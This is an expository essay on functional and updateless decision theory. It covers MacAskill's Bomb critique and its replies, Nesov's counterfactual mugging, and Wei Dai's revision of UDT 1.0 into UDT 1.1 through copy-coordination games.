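Suppose she is sure she will take Right. An accurate predictor would then have left the bomb, and given an accurate predictor, responding with "Left" would have saved her $100, so she takes Left. Now suppose she is sure she will take Left. Only a mistake by the predictor can then explain the bomb, and given that mistake, responding with "Right" would have saved her life, so she takes Right. As in mechanical blackmail, being sure she will do either act gives her a reason to do the other.

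Most agents who are unsure what they would do on seeing a bomb will take Left. Let r be the probability such an agent gave beforehand to taking Right in that case. After she sees a bomb, the odds that the predictor was right are (1 − ε)r to ε(1 − r). If D is a trillion dollars, she takes Left whenever r is above about 10⁻¹⁴. But if she can follow this reasoning, she will foresee that she takes Left. That pushes r towards zero, which gives her a reason to take Right. Her expectation and her choice could agree only at the threshold, where she is indifferent, and only if she chose Right at random about once in a hundred trillion times.

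This instability depends on four assumptions. The predictor must forecast her response to a visible bomb. Whether the forecast is wrong must not depend on her response, or she could not hold the error fixed while changing the response. She must have a definite prior expectation about herself. And she must let the bomb vary in her hypotheticals, because if she holds it in place, she is again comparing D with $100.

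MacAskill explains the verdict by holding the predictor's accuracy fixed and reasoning that the simulation would have matched her. This gives an agent who expected to take Right a reason to take Left. But an agent who knows she follows FDT and sees the bomb can infer that the simulation did not match her. If she reasoned from that fact, she would take Right. She takes Left under equation (4) because the formula gives the mistake its prior probability of 10⁻²⁴, even though she can see that it happened. If she updated on seeing the bomb, her link with the simulation would not be enough to make her take Left.

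### What the simulation saw

Wei Dai, who devised UDT, noticed that MacAskill does not specify what the simulation sees. Suppose it sees an empty Left box. It should obviously take Left, and so should the agent if she finds the box empty. If she finds a bomb instead, the predictor must have made its rare mistake, and her response to a bomb did not influence the prediction. She should therefore take Right, and Dai points out that UDT also recommends this. The policy "take Left unless there is a bomb in it" has an expected cost of ε × $100, which is practically nothing. Equation (4) recommends Right as well, since her response to a bomb matters only when there is one.

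A reader replying to *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* asked why a supporter of FDT would not just adopt that policy. She would adopt it in this version of the case. The policy fails only if the simulation sees a bomb, because the predictor then learns about the exception and the policy costs her nearly $100.

The note causes a similar difficulty. A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) observed that a predictor cannot always leave a truthful note about which box the agent will take and still have a tiny error rate with every agent, because an agent could read the note and take the other box. The commenter then considered a predictor that leaves notes with a very low fixed probability, regardless of the prediction. If the notes are reliable enough, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when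 there is a note reporting a bomb. This resembles the version with an empty box, because the predictor is nearly always forecasting what the agent does without a note.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* adds that a note written before the simulation ran could not give the agent any information about the bomb. For the note to be informative, the predictor must work out what she would do after reading it, and leave both note and bomb only if she would take Right. Elias Schmied made this explicit in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), where the predictor forecasts what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. In this version, Right holds a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. FDT still recommends Left, so MacAskill's example still works after the correction.

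### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, who regards FDT as an umbrella term that its authors left vague partly on purpose, answered MacAskill by offering UDT as the concrete version. "UDT gets the most utility" means that it gets the highest expected utility under the prior that defines the problem, and taking Left is correct by that standard. The odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. Demski compares the agent in front of the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at those odds and complains that the bet no longer looks rational. Vaniver compares criticizing the choice of Left to mocking people for boarding a plane that crashed.

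These comparisons leave out what bothers the critics, which is that the agent can still take the other box. The gambler cannot take back his stake once the dice have landed, and the passengers cannot get off the plane. Bentham's Bulldog argues that by this point the agent knows that burning herself will achieve nothing. The odds show that being disposed to take Left was a good bet, but they don't settle whether she should now act on that disposition.

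The defence also cannot rest on how rarely she loses. Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor that puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those it predicts would cut off a leg thirty years later for no benefit. It is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose waking is worth $1,000,000 to her and the leg $100,000. Under the prior, the expected value of being someone who would cut it off is 0.999 × $900,000 = $899,100, compared with $1,000 for being someone who would not. So under equation (4) she cuts off her leg, and unlike in Bomb, the loss is the normal result for people like her. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the fare. A supporter of FDT has to defend the loss as a condition of waking up rather than as bad luck.

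Demski's gambling analogy is a weaker defence than his requirement that a decision problem include how agents come to be in it. MacAskill describes Bomb from an updated perspective, with the bomb already there, and Demski admits that UDT in a sense changes the problem by going back to the prior. But he thinks the description gives a reason to do this, since it includes an error rate and what the predictor would have done otherwise. If MacAskill had specified only that Left is deadly and Right costs $100, followers of CDT and EDT would regard it as the same problem, but a follower of FDT would regard it as a very different one and take Right.

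In equation (4), the bomb belongs in the observation x if the problem includes the process that led her to see it, and in the distribution P if it does not. Yudkowsky and Soares give less guidance than this on what to put in x and what to put in P. Under this rule, what she should do depends on how much of the history the problem's description includes, which a critic may find as strange as the verdict on the bomb.

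Demski thinks a version of FDT could accept Guaranteed Payoffs for problems where nothing is uncertain, even in the prior. Bomb would not be one of them, because the predictor might be wrong. If the predictor could not be wrong, someone who would take Left would never see a bomb.

#### Bomb as a game with one player

Demski also applies his comparison between UDT and one-player game trees to Bomb. In such a tree, positions the player cannot tell apart form an *information set*, and a strategy assigns one act to each set. UDT's answer is the strategy that is best from the start, and CDT's answer comes from requiring the strategy to be best from each later point too.

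Putting Bomb into this form takes some care, because the probabilities of chance moves in an ordinary tree cannot depend on the player's strategy. One solution is to make the simulation's choice the player's first move and put it in the same information set as the real choice in front of a bomb, so that she has to make the same choice at both positions. "Left" then costs εD and "Right" costs (1 − ε) × $100, as under equation (4).

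A critic could instead put the two choices in separate information sets, arguing that the agent knows she is real. The best strategy is then to choose Left as the simulation and Right when facing an actual bomb, at an expected cost of ε × $100. The game tree supports taking Left only if we already assume that she cannot tell the two positions apart, or at least cannot respond to them differently.

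#### The missing criterion

As MacAskill complained, the 2017 paper never names expected utility calculated from the prior as its standard. At one point it does define "utility achieved", as how much agents can be expected to get "on average, if they face the dilemma repeatedly". This definition doesn't settle which box to take in Bomb, because the answer depends on when the dilemma begins. Agents who would take Left do better on average if it begins when they walk up to the boxes, while those who would take Right do better if it begins with a bomb in view.

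Demski explained the omission by the paper's focus on cases where uncertainty about logic makes it unclear what the prior expects. He interpreted the paper's claim that FDT does better as a claim that FDT recommends the acts that are best by UDT's standard. Where FDT does not recommend those acts, he wrote, "I mostly don't endorse the claim that it does better". His defence therefore covers FDT only as far as it agrees with UDT. Since he states UDT's standard in terms of policies, his defence does not support a version of FDT that updates on the bomb.

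### The avocado sandwich

MacAskill used his sandwich example to argue that the prior is the wrong standard for choosing, even in ordinary life. He thought FDT would recommend an avocado sandwich to someone who has tasted both avocado and hummus and now prefers hummus.

Some numbers show where this goes wrong. Suppose that before tasting she was 70% confident that she would prefer avocado. She gets 10 units of utility from the sandwich she prefers and 4 from the other. By her prior, the policies are worth:

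| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Always eat avocado | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 |
| Always eat hummus | 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.8 |
| Eat whichever she turns out to prefer | 10 |
| Eat whichever she turns out to like less | 4 |

The third policy, the one Demski had in mind, is the best, and under it she eats hummus now that she knows she prefers it.

Equation (4) gives the same result without policies. She has discovered that she prefers hummus, so she sets the variable for her response to *that* discovery. Suppose she expects she would have eaten avocado if she had preferred it. Setting the response to "hummus" is worth 10 under her prior, and setting it to "avocado" is worth 8.2. She still uses a 70% probability of preferring avocado in both calculations, but those cases add the same amount to each.

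We get MacAskill's result only if we remove the observation from the formula. A single variable then represents what she eats, whatever she has discovered, and avocado beats hummus by 8.2 to 5.8. MacAskill's notation for FDT doesn't include an observation, and neither does the formula in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which he had read in a revised version. His mistake is therefore understandable, but the 2017 formula does include the observation, in the name of the variable.

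Vaniver similarly reported having been confused for a while by the word "updatelessness" because it sounded like "don't take input from your environment". Nobody is predicting which sandwich the agent will eat, so updating and evaluating from the prior lead to the same choice, as they did with the umbrella. They lead to different choices in the Bomb case because the agent's response to seeing a bomb affects how likely she is to see one.

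### Could the agent be the simulation?

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* rejects MacAskill's claim that the agent in Bomb takes Left in full knowledge that she will burn. Its argument starts from a case called Identical Rooms, in which someone wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on a fair coin toss. She may take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average. She cannot tell how the coin landed, so it doesn't help her to ask whether she should take the box given tails. The post claims that the agent in Bomb is in the same position. The simulation sees what she sees, so she cannot know that she is the real agent, and if she is the simulation, taking Left leads to an empty box and no payment.

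As with the blackmailer's letter, the possibility that she is a simulation gives an updating agent who cares about the original a reason to take Left only if she already expects to take it. If she expects to take Right, there is about one real viewer of a bomb for each simulated one, so taking Left would give her about an even chance of dying to save $100. If she expects to take Left, real bombs hardly ever appear, so she is almost certainly the simulation. One commenter on MacAskill's post wrote that an agent in this position is almost certainly a simulation, but that is true only if she expects to take Left.

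FDT's recommendation does not depend on the predictor using a simulation. A reader of the 2025 post pointed out that FDT would still recommend Left if the predictor had deduced the agent's choice by examining her brain, in which case she would have little reason to suspect that she was simulated.

Bentham's Bulldog also replies that we can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, in which case she knows she is not the simulation. And if she were the simulation and cared only about herself, he adds, she would have no reason to save the original person $100. A commenter answered the first point by arguing that if she can notice such a difference, the simulation is not a good predictor of her, but that follows only if noticing it would affect her choice. *Notes on "Can you control the past"* (2022) offers a more radical defence, holding that when an algorithm runs in several places, there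 is no further fact about which instance is really you. If that is right, she cannot appeal to being the real one.

Dai takes the point about self-interest more seriously than most defenders do. An agent's selfishness may be *indexical*, meaning that she cares about whoever she happens to be and not about her copies. When such an agent sees the bomb, she reasons that her choice makes no difference to her if she is the simulation, since the simulation ends as soon as she has chosen, and that Left will burn her if she is real. So she takes Right. UDT cannot represent her preferences, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me", and so UDT makes her treat her copies' interests as her own.

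A commenter in the 2026 discussion illustrated such preferences with ice cream. Someone is copied, and one of the copies must choose between one scoop for himself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, he wants whichever copy gets the choice to pick the two scoops for the other. Afterwards, the copy who gets the choice takes the one scoop for himself if he is indexically selfish.

Dai concluded that a version of the Bomb argument does work against applying UDT to humans, who plausibly have some preferences of this kind. He did not think it mattered for designing an AI, because there seemed to be no reason to make an AI selfish in this way. Someone objected that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to taking Left before she opened her eyes. Dai agreed, but thought she could answer that she had not bound herself, and he did not know how to refute her without showing that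 her values were mistaken. This version of the argument is a stronger objection than Guaranteed Payoffs, because it rests on what she wants and does not simply assume that she should judge her options by what she now knows.

### Recasting the theory as one about commitment

Schmied tries to end the dispute by assigning the two sides different subjects. Everyone agrees that binding oneself in advance can be beneficial, so Schmied proposes a single "great commitment": to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to. *Commitment theory* would study what this covers, while decision theory would still study which acts are rational. Someone who has made the great commitment acts as FDT recommends but can agree with MacAskill that taking Left is irrational. In Schmied's telling, she weeps and reaches for the Right box, but finds that she cannot betray her past self.

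The proposal separates two questions that arguments about Bomb often conflate. Schmied treats which kind of dependence an agent should recognise as a matter for decision theory, and whether the agent updates as a matter for commitment theory. On this account, the verdict on Bomb comes from not updating. Schmied also remarks that many people think of FDT in a form closer to TDT, which is usually described as updating.

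Commitment theory and FDT can disagree when the prediction precedes the commitment. If a follower of CDT makes the great commitment after the predictor has died, she does not cause the Left box to be empty, so by her own standard the commitment brings her no benefit in this problem. Schmied replies that nobody has been predicting people closely enough, before they commit, for this to matter. That may well be true of actual people, but it does not resolve a thought experiment that stipulates such a predictor.

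One reader of Schmied's post objected that taking Left requires enormous confidence in a decision theory. Left is better by about $100 if the agent should evaluate acts by the prior, and worse by about D if she should update. Suppose she divides her credence between these two views and weighs the amounts accordingly. If D is a trillion dollars, she should take Left only if she gives updating less than about one chance in ten billion of being right. Philosophers disagree about whether one can combine the recommendations of rival theories in this way. If one can, hardly anybody should take Left, including people who find FDT convincing, and an accurate predictor would put a bomb in Left for all of them, so they would each pay $100 to take Right.

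Dai wanted to keep the word "rational". He thought a central aim of this work was to find an account on which an agent should always do what is rational, and that it was premature to concede that she must sometimes force her future self to be irrational. Schmied replied that the new framing was mainly a way to start conversations, and that one could equally speak of two facets of rationality. Dai still worried that the framing would win agreement in the short run but cause more confusion later.

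Schmied does not regard commitment theory as the final answer either. The theory is the starting point of a longer series, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, which argues that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments. Schmied thinks that showing Left to be the correct decision, and not just the one an agent would have bound herself to make, requires taking a position on whether the possibilities without a bomb are in some sense real.

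## Counterfactual mugging and the first version of updateless decision theory

In the Bomb case, the transparent Newcomb problem and both blackmail problems, what the agent sees depends on how a predictor expected her to respond. An agent who updates can therefore sometimes agree with FDT, because she can suppose that she would have seen something else if her response were different. She cannot suppose this in counterfactual mugging, where a coin toss determines what she sees.

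Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest and almost perfect predictor, tells the agent that it has tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails. Omega had decided beforehand to ask her for $100 if the coin landed tails. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay the $100 after tails. She had never heard of the game, so she could not commit in advance to paying, and she will never meet Omega again.

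Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses has an expected value of zero. After the coin lands tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her no benefit. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a copy of her might collect the $10,000 in another branch, so Nesov stipulates that the coin lands tails in nearly all branches.

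### Why the coin makes a cleaner test

Suppose the agent intervenes on her decision function and then conditions on tails. Paying leaves her $100 poorer and refusing costs nothing, so she refuses. She also refuses if she updates first, whatever she had expected to do. She learns nothing about the predictor from seeing tails, because the coin lands tails half the time whatever she is disposed to do. When she imagines a different response, Omega's prediction changes with it, but the prediction matters only after heads, and her response doesn't affect the coin. With transparent boxes, by contrast, an agent who updated first usually left the $1,000 behind, and in mechanical blackmail she refused to pay if she had been confident that she would pay.

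The umbrella problem with the shopkeeper has the same structure, with a forecast of rain in place of tails. The agent can't influence how often she hears "rain", but her response to it affects what she gets on dry days. So updating and prior evaluation agree under two assumptions, and only one of them fails here.

The coin also makes it easier to compare groups of agents, because about half of the payers and half of the refusers see tails, whereas hardly any two-boxers saw a full box in the transparent Newcomb problem. Payers still average $4,950 and refusers nothing, but among the agents whom Omega asks for money, payers end up $100 worse off than refusers.

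MacDermott and colleagues describe the original definition of FDT as updatelessness combined with a different notion of causality. The twin prisoner's dilemma tests only the notion of causality, since neither twin observes anything before choosing. Counterfactual mugging comes close to testing only updatelessness, but the agent pays only if the prediction depends on what she imagines changing. If she uses the prior but counts only the effects of her physical act, paying loses her $50 on average, so she refuses. If the prediction does depend on what she imagines changing, then with these payoffs paying is better under the prior whenever Omega's predictions are right more than 50.5% of the time.

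The test works less well if Omega predicts by simulation. AlephNeil (2010), in *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, argues that the mugging is equivalent to a game in which the agent also makes Omega's move, if a person does not differ in principle from a functionally identical automaton. In that game, she faces the same request whichever way the coin lands, without knowing how it landed. Paying loses $100 in one case and earns $10,000 in the other.

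An updating agent might pay in that game too. Suppose Omega runs a conscious simulation of her only if the coin lands heads. Someone who hears "tails" is then equally likely to be the real agent or the simulation, and if she cares about the real agent's money, she expects to gain $4,950 by paying. The odds of being a simulation depended heavily on what she expected herself to do in the blackmail and Bomb cases, but here they are even whatever she expects. The mugging therefore separates updating agents from updateless ones only if she knows that she is not a simulation.

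### Should she pay?

Nesov did not treat the answer as obvious. He asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit could count as winning.

One argument for paying is that, before the toss, an agent who knew about the game would gladly sign a contract under which she loses $1,000 if she ever refuses Omega. A commenter on Nesov's post made the argument without a contract. Suppose Omega tells her that it would have given her $10,000, but its simulation of her refused to pay. She would wish she were the sort of person who pays, and such a person has to pay when asked. As with the transparent boxes, an agent who updates can accept all of this except the last step, that she has to pay when asked.

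Another commenter compared the mugging to a lottery. While a woman is out, her neighbour buys her one of the last two tickets for $100. The other ticket wins $10,000, and he asks for his $100 back. Several people agreed that she owes him the money. Others pointed out that she has a continuing relationship with him, and that nothing in the story makes her winnings depend on whether she would have repaid him. People who think she should pay the neighbour may therefore have reasons that don't apply to Omega.

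*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a game about secrets that it treats as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. Alice receives a card that is high or low with equal probability, and she may show it to another player. Suppose she loses $1 if he becomes sure that her card is high, 25 cents if he thinks both equally likely, and nothing if he is sure it is low. When her card is low, showing it saves her 25 cents. But if she would show a low card, hiding a card reveals that it is high, so she loses $1 whenever she gets a high one. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing any card costs her 25. The game makes the policy of paying in counterfactual mugging look less strange, because people do value being able to keep a secret, and that can require staying silent when they have nothing to hide.

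Some defenders of paying use a symmetrical version of the mugging. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who would pay either way gets $9,900 for certain, and one who would refuse either way gets nothing. But someone can pay in this game and still refuse in Nesov's original. If she regards her responses to heads and tails as the outcome of the same reasoning, paying in the symmetrical game brings her money in the world she is actually in, which paying in Nesov's game never does.

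The simplest argument against paying is that the agent knows how the coin landed. Commenters also tested the case for paying by raising the stakes. In one version, Omega would have revealed something of immense value if the coin had landed heads, but it landed tails, and Omega now asks the agent to murder 15 people. One commenter said they would do it. Another replied that anyone who seems to face such a choice has more likely gone insane, which others thought avoided the question. Whatever Omega asks for, the calculation from before the toss favors agreeing if the prize for heads is large enough.

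### Timeless decision theory and the coin

Yudkowsky discussed the problem in July 2009, in *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, with a payment of $1,000 and a reward of $1,000,000. He thought that paying was the only reflectively consistent answer, because an agent who expected many such offers would rewrite herself to accept them. But he admitted that he had no general theory under which she would pay. He explained that by the time Omega asks, he already knows how the coin landed, and so that he won't get the million. He wanted to decide as if he did not know this and then act on the decision, but he could not turn that idea into an algorithm.

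A month later, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he gave this formula for TDT:

argmax_A Σ_O U(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe).

The boxed arrow means that setting the computation's output to A leads to outcome O. Yudkowsky doesn't define "rest of universe", but if it includes the coin, an agent who knows the coin landed tails gives heads no weight and refuses to pay. Under the same formula, she pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because her rescue depends on what her computation returns.

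Other sources more directly blame updating for a TDT agent's refusal to pay. LessWrong's wiki article *timeless decision theory* explains that a TDT agent updates before she calculates expected utility, so she misses the benefits her policy would have had if the coin had landed the other way. It calls UDT clearly superior partly for this reason. Arbital likewise lists being "Counterfactually Muggable" among the features of updateless theories, and calls these theories the second major update after the invention of TDT.

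The wiki article is less consistent about FDT. It describes FDT as TDT's successor because FDT "backs off from the fundamental mistake" of updating, yet it also calls the 2017 paper agnostic between updating and not updating. If the paper is agnostic, FDT allows an agent to avoid updating but doesn't require it.

Not everyone agreed that TDT refuses to pay. An older LessWrong wiki page, *Counterfactual mugging*, says that TDT's answer "seems undefined". In a November 2010 thread, *Does TDT pay in Counterfactual Mugging?*, someone wondered why people weren't using TDT's refusal as a decisive argument for UDT. One person replied that TDT was underspecified, and that Nesov thought it could be set up by hand to pay. Another reply said that most people did consider the mugging a good argument for UDT.

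A commenter in *Counterfactual mugging: alien abduction edition* described how to set TDT up in this way, by explicitly including the counterfactual world in the agent's dependency graph as something she cares about. Learning that the coin landed tails then doesn't remove the heads world from her calculation. The commenter conceded that TDT does not reach this answer naturally. Similarly, putting an observation into P in equation (4) makes an agent update on it. Both methods change the answer by changing the model while keeping the formula the same.

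### How UDT 1.0 works

Dai published UDT 1.0 in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. His agent is a computer program with access to its own source code, S. It receives an input string X, which contains all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output string Y.

To evaluate Y, Dai asks what would follow if S returned Y on input X. Any program that calls S with input X would receive Y and continue from there. So would any program that calls S′ with input X, where S′ is different code that is logically equivalent to S and therefore always returns the same output. The behaviour of a predictor who reasons accurately about S also depends on what S returns.

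Dai then treats the universe as a program that calls S. The agent may not know which program that is, so its designer gives it a list of world programs W₁, W₂ and so on. The agent also has a utility function over their execution histories, where E₁ is a complete record of how W₁ runs. If what the agent wants in one world doesn't depend on what happens in another, the utility function amounts to a probability for each world program and a utility for each history.

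No agent can work out everything that follows logically from returning Y. Dai therefore assumes a subroutine that he calls the "mathematical intuition". For each Y, it assigns a probability P_Y(E) to every combination E of execution histories. He leaves open how it would do so. The agent then returns

Y* = argmax_Y Σ_E P_Y(E) · U(E).

The input X identifies which output the agent is supposing, namely the one that S returns on X. The sum does not condition on having received X.

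Counterfactual mugging is Dai's first example. His world program starts the agent with $100 and then tosses the coin. In Dai's version Omega asks for money after heads, but the table swaps heads and tails to match Nesov's version.

| Coin | What the world program does | Balance if S would give | Balance if S would refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give" | $0 | $100 |
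| Heads | calls Omega's prediction routine and adds $10,000 if it returns "give" | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | | $5,050 | $100 |

So S returns "give", which is better by $4,950. These figures assume a perfect predictor, but Dai requires only that the mathematical intuition, when applied to the prediction routine, assign a sufficiently higher probability to a prediction of "give" if S returns "give". Here an increase of just over one percentage point is enough.

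### Updating without an explicit update

Dai remarks that his theory does not do Bayesian updating explicitly. Suppose S receives the input "tails", and the list includes a world program that never calls S with that input and contains nothing that predicts S's response to it. That program runs the same way whatever S returns for "tails", so it adds the same amount to every total and S can ignore it. An updating agent would set that program's probability to zero and rescale the rest, which leads to the same choice.

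When the coin lands heads, the mugging program doesn't call S with "tails" either, so an updating agent would discard that case too. But the program does call the prediction routine, whose result depends on S, so the case affects the comparison and S has to keep it.

In Dai's second example, UDT 1.0 gives the same answers as an agent that learns by updating. An urn holds five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent receives the record of earlier draws as input and gives a probability that the next ball is red. A logarithmic score rewards it for putting high probability on what happens. UDT 1.0 picks the number that, if returned after that record, gives the best average score over all the orders in which the balls might come out. That number is the proportion of red balls among those remaining, so the agent answers 5/10 at first, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two.

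AlephNeil condensed the theory to the instruction to maximise *unconditional* expected utility. This doesn't specify where the unconditional probabilities come from. In UDT 1.0, the designer supplies them by coding the world programs and their weights into S. In the comments on his post, Dai also tried a simpler rule. The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write a table with the best output for every possible input, and returns the entry for its input X. The agent pays Omega under this rule too, because paying had the higher expected utility when the creator wrote the code.

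So it matters when the agent was coded. A designer who had already seen the coin land tails could leave out the heads case, and the resulting agent would refuse to pay. Another difficulty, raised in *Embedded Agency*, is that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. The agent in Nesov's story had never heard of Omega's game.

### What FDT recommends

Yudkowsky and Soares never mention counterfactual mugging in the 2017 paper, although they cite Dai's post. In every problem where they give the agent something to update on, her response affects what she observes.

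Under Yudkowsky and Soares's equation (4), an agent who has observed tails sets the variable FDT(P, G, tails). If heads has a probability of one half under P, setting the variable to "pay" is worth $4,950 and setting it to "refuse" is worth nothing, so she pays on the prior-act reading. She also pays on the policy reading, because she has no decision to make after heads, so the only policies to compare are paying and refusing after tails. She refuses on the updating reading.

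Under equation (4), she should also refuse if P is already conditioned on the result of the toss. Heads then has probability zero, so paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

The paper's informal explanations conflict on this case. Yudkowsky and Soares defend an agent who ignores the arrival of a blackmail letter by saying she should consider that she might have observed something different if her action were different. That reasoning doesn't help in counterfactual mugging, because the coin would have landed tails whatever the agent did. A reader who took it to be the whole reason for not conditioning would expect an FDT agent to refuse to pay. But Yudkowsky and Soares also write that FDT agents always act as they would have precommitted to act. This supports equation (4), since the agent would have committed to paying before the toss.

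Omega tells her the rules and the result together, so it is not obvious how to divide what she knows between P and x. To conclude that she should pay, one puts the rules into P and the result into x, much as the paper treats the rules of its own problems as background. A commenter on Nesov's post objected to this kind of division, asking why she may use what she learned about the game if she has to ignore what she learned about the coin.

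The objection matters because there could be other predictors. Another commenter had imagined "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would *refuse* Omega. Suppose that, before either appears, the agent has a probability p of meeting No-mega and 1 − p of playing Omega's game. Being someone who pays is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and being someone who refuses is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. The agent can ignore No-mega and pay if her knowledge that she faces Omega is part of P, but she has to estimate p first if that knowledge is part of x. UDT 1.0 requires her to estimate p, because X includes everything she has ever learned.

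### UDT 1.0 and equation (4) compared

UDT 1.0 and equation (4) use the observation in the same way. In both, the observation determines which output the agent supposes to be different, and she then averages over cases, including those in which she would have observed something else. The two differ in how she makes the supposition and in where the rest of her knowledge enters the calculation.

| | TDT, 2009 formula | UDT 1.0 | FDT, equation (4) |
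|---|---|---|---|
| How she supposes an output | intervention | "mathematical intuition", which Dai meant to be close to conditioning | intervention |
| Role of the observation | a condition | identifies the output | identifies the output |
| Everything else she has learned | "rest of universe" | part of the input X | P or x, with no general rule |
| Counterfactual mugging | refuses, if the coin counts as part of the rest | pays, if the designer gave heads its weight | pays, if the coin is still open in P |

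Dai's post does not say whether the mathematical intuition conditions on the output. According to LessWrong, he intended UDT to be much closer to EDT than to CDT, which fits Soares's recollection that Dai hoped for a method based on conditioning.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference between conditioning and intervening with an agent who may take either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If she conditions on taking the $1, she infers that she probably had a good reason, such as a stranger nearby who buys $1 bills for $1,000. If she intervenes, she finds only that she has $99 less than if she had taken the $100. Their example is about acts, but the same worry applies to outputs. If an agent knows that S picks the best option and conditions on S returning "take the $1", she might conclude that the $1 bill is the better choice.

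Intervening requires someone to first supply a graph of what depends logically on what. Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to find these dependencies is perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. The evidential formula in their footnote 9 needs no graph and is the closest thing in the paper to UDT 1.0. They set it aside because nobody had defined conditional probabilities that work when the condition is a false statement of logic.

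The two methods agree in counterfactual mugging because, apart from the agent's own payment, only Omega's prediction varies with her output. Both theories also rank outputs for a single input, so they rely on her beliefs about what she would do on other inputs. Those beliefs have no effect here, since she has only one choice to make, but Dai revised his theory in February 2010 because it ranked outputs this way.

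## Two agents with different inputs: why UDT 1.0 became UDT 1.1

Dai revised UDT 1.0 because of a game between two copies of the same agent.

Omega tells the agent that it has just copied her and given the two copies different numbers, 1 and 2. Her number is 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

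Anyone who can plan for both copies can easily solve the game by assigning A to number 1 and B to number 2. When commenters offered solutions like this, Dai replied that the right answer was obvious and that he was asking whether an algorithm could reach it just by working out how the copies' outputs depend on each other.

### Why the other copy's output stays open

Under UDT 1.0, the agent receives the input "1" and works out what would follow if her source code S returned A on that input. The $10 depends on what S returns on the input "2", which her supposition does not settle. Yudkowsky and Soares's two calculators show the same number because both are working out the same sum, but the copies here are more like two calculators of the same make working on different sums.

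Dai tried both possible answers. Suppose that if S returns A on "1", it also returns A on "2". By symmetry, returning B on "1" then implies returning B on "2", so the agent expects nothing from either option. Suppose instead that returning A on "1" implies returning B on "2". Then returning B on "1" implies returning A on "2", and the agent expects $10 either way, so she might as well return A. The other copy reasons the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

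She could also treat the other copy's output as fixed but unknown. If she thinks number 2 will return B with probability q, then A is worth $10q and B is worth $10(1 − q), so she returns A if q is above one half. Number 2 makes the same calculation with her own estimate of what number 1 will return. They get the money only if one copy expects A and the other expects B, and nothing in UDT 1.0 gives them these opposite expectations.

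Updating makes no difference here. However the game goes, there is a copy with each number, so the agent cannot rule anything out by learning that hers is 1. The outcome depends instead on whether she chooses an act or a policy.

### Ranking whole mappings

Under Dai's revised theory, UDT 1.1, the agent works out what would follow from each mapping from inputs to outputs that she could implement, without using the input she received. She then chooses the best mapping and applies it to her input.

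| Output for "1" | Output for "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

Two mappings tie for best. Since the copies run the same code, they both choose the same mapping, say A for "1" and B for "2", so number 1 returns A and number 2 returns B. They win the money only because they break the tie in the same way, which made them lose it under UDT 1.0.

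McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a formal statement from 2011, gives the expected utility of a mapping f as

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E).

As in UDT 1.0, E is a combination of execution histories and M is the "mathematical intuition" that supplies the probabilities. M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent were to implement the mapping f. On input X, the agent returns f*(X), where f* is the mapping with the highest expected utility.

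In McAllister's statement of UDT 1.0, the corresponding probability is M(X, Y, E), where Y is the output the agent supposes she returns on input X. UDT 1.1's calculation doesn't use the input she receives, so she can rank the mappings before she receives any input. If she remembers f*, she never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

When explaining how his original theory solved a problem, Dai often said that the agent finds the best whole function and returns that function's output. But the algorithm he had published searched only for the best output for the input received. He had assumed that both methods would give the same result, because the agent takes account of correlations between different instances of herself.

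### Ten dollars or twenty

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives another example in which UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 differ. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent how it landed, and offers her a choice between $10 and $20. He also simulates what she would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and gives her nothing unless the two answers match.

Suppose the coin lands heads. Under UDT 1.0, the agent compares her two possible answers to heads, and we can assume she holds her answer to tails fixed. Let r be the probability that she would say "$20" after tails. Then saying "$20" after heads is worth 20r dollars and saying "$10" is worth 10(1 − r) dollars, so she says "$10" if r is below one third. She makes the same choice whether she counts only the heads case or averages over both, because her payoff after tails depends on the same pair of answers.

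Under UDT 1.1, she compares the pairs of answers directly:

| Policy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| "$20" after either result | $20 |
| "$10" after either result | $10 |
| Different answers | $0 |

She therefore always says "$20".

The mistake under UDT 1.0 can be self-confirming. An agent who expects to say "$10" after tails has a good reason to say "$10" after heads, and vice versa. Her expectations are correct, and she would lose money by changing either answer alone, but she gets $10 when she could have had $20.

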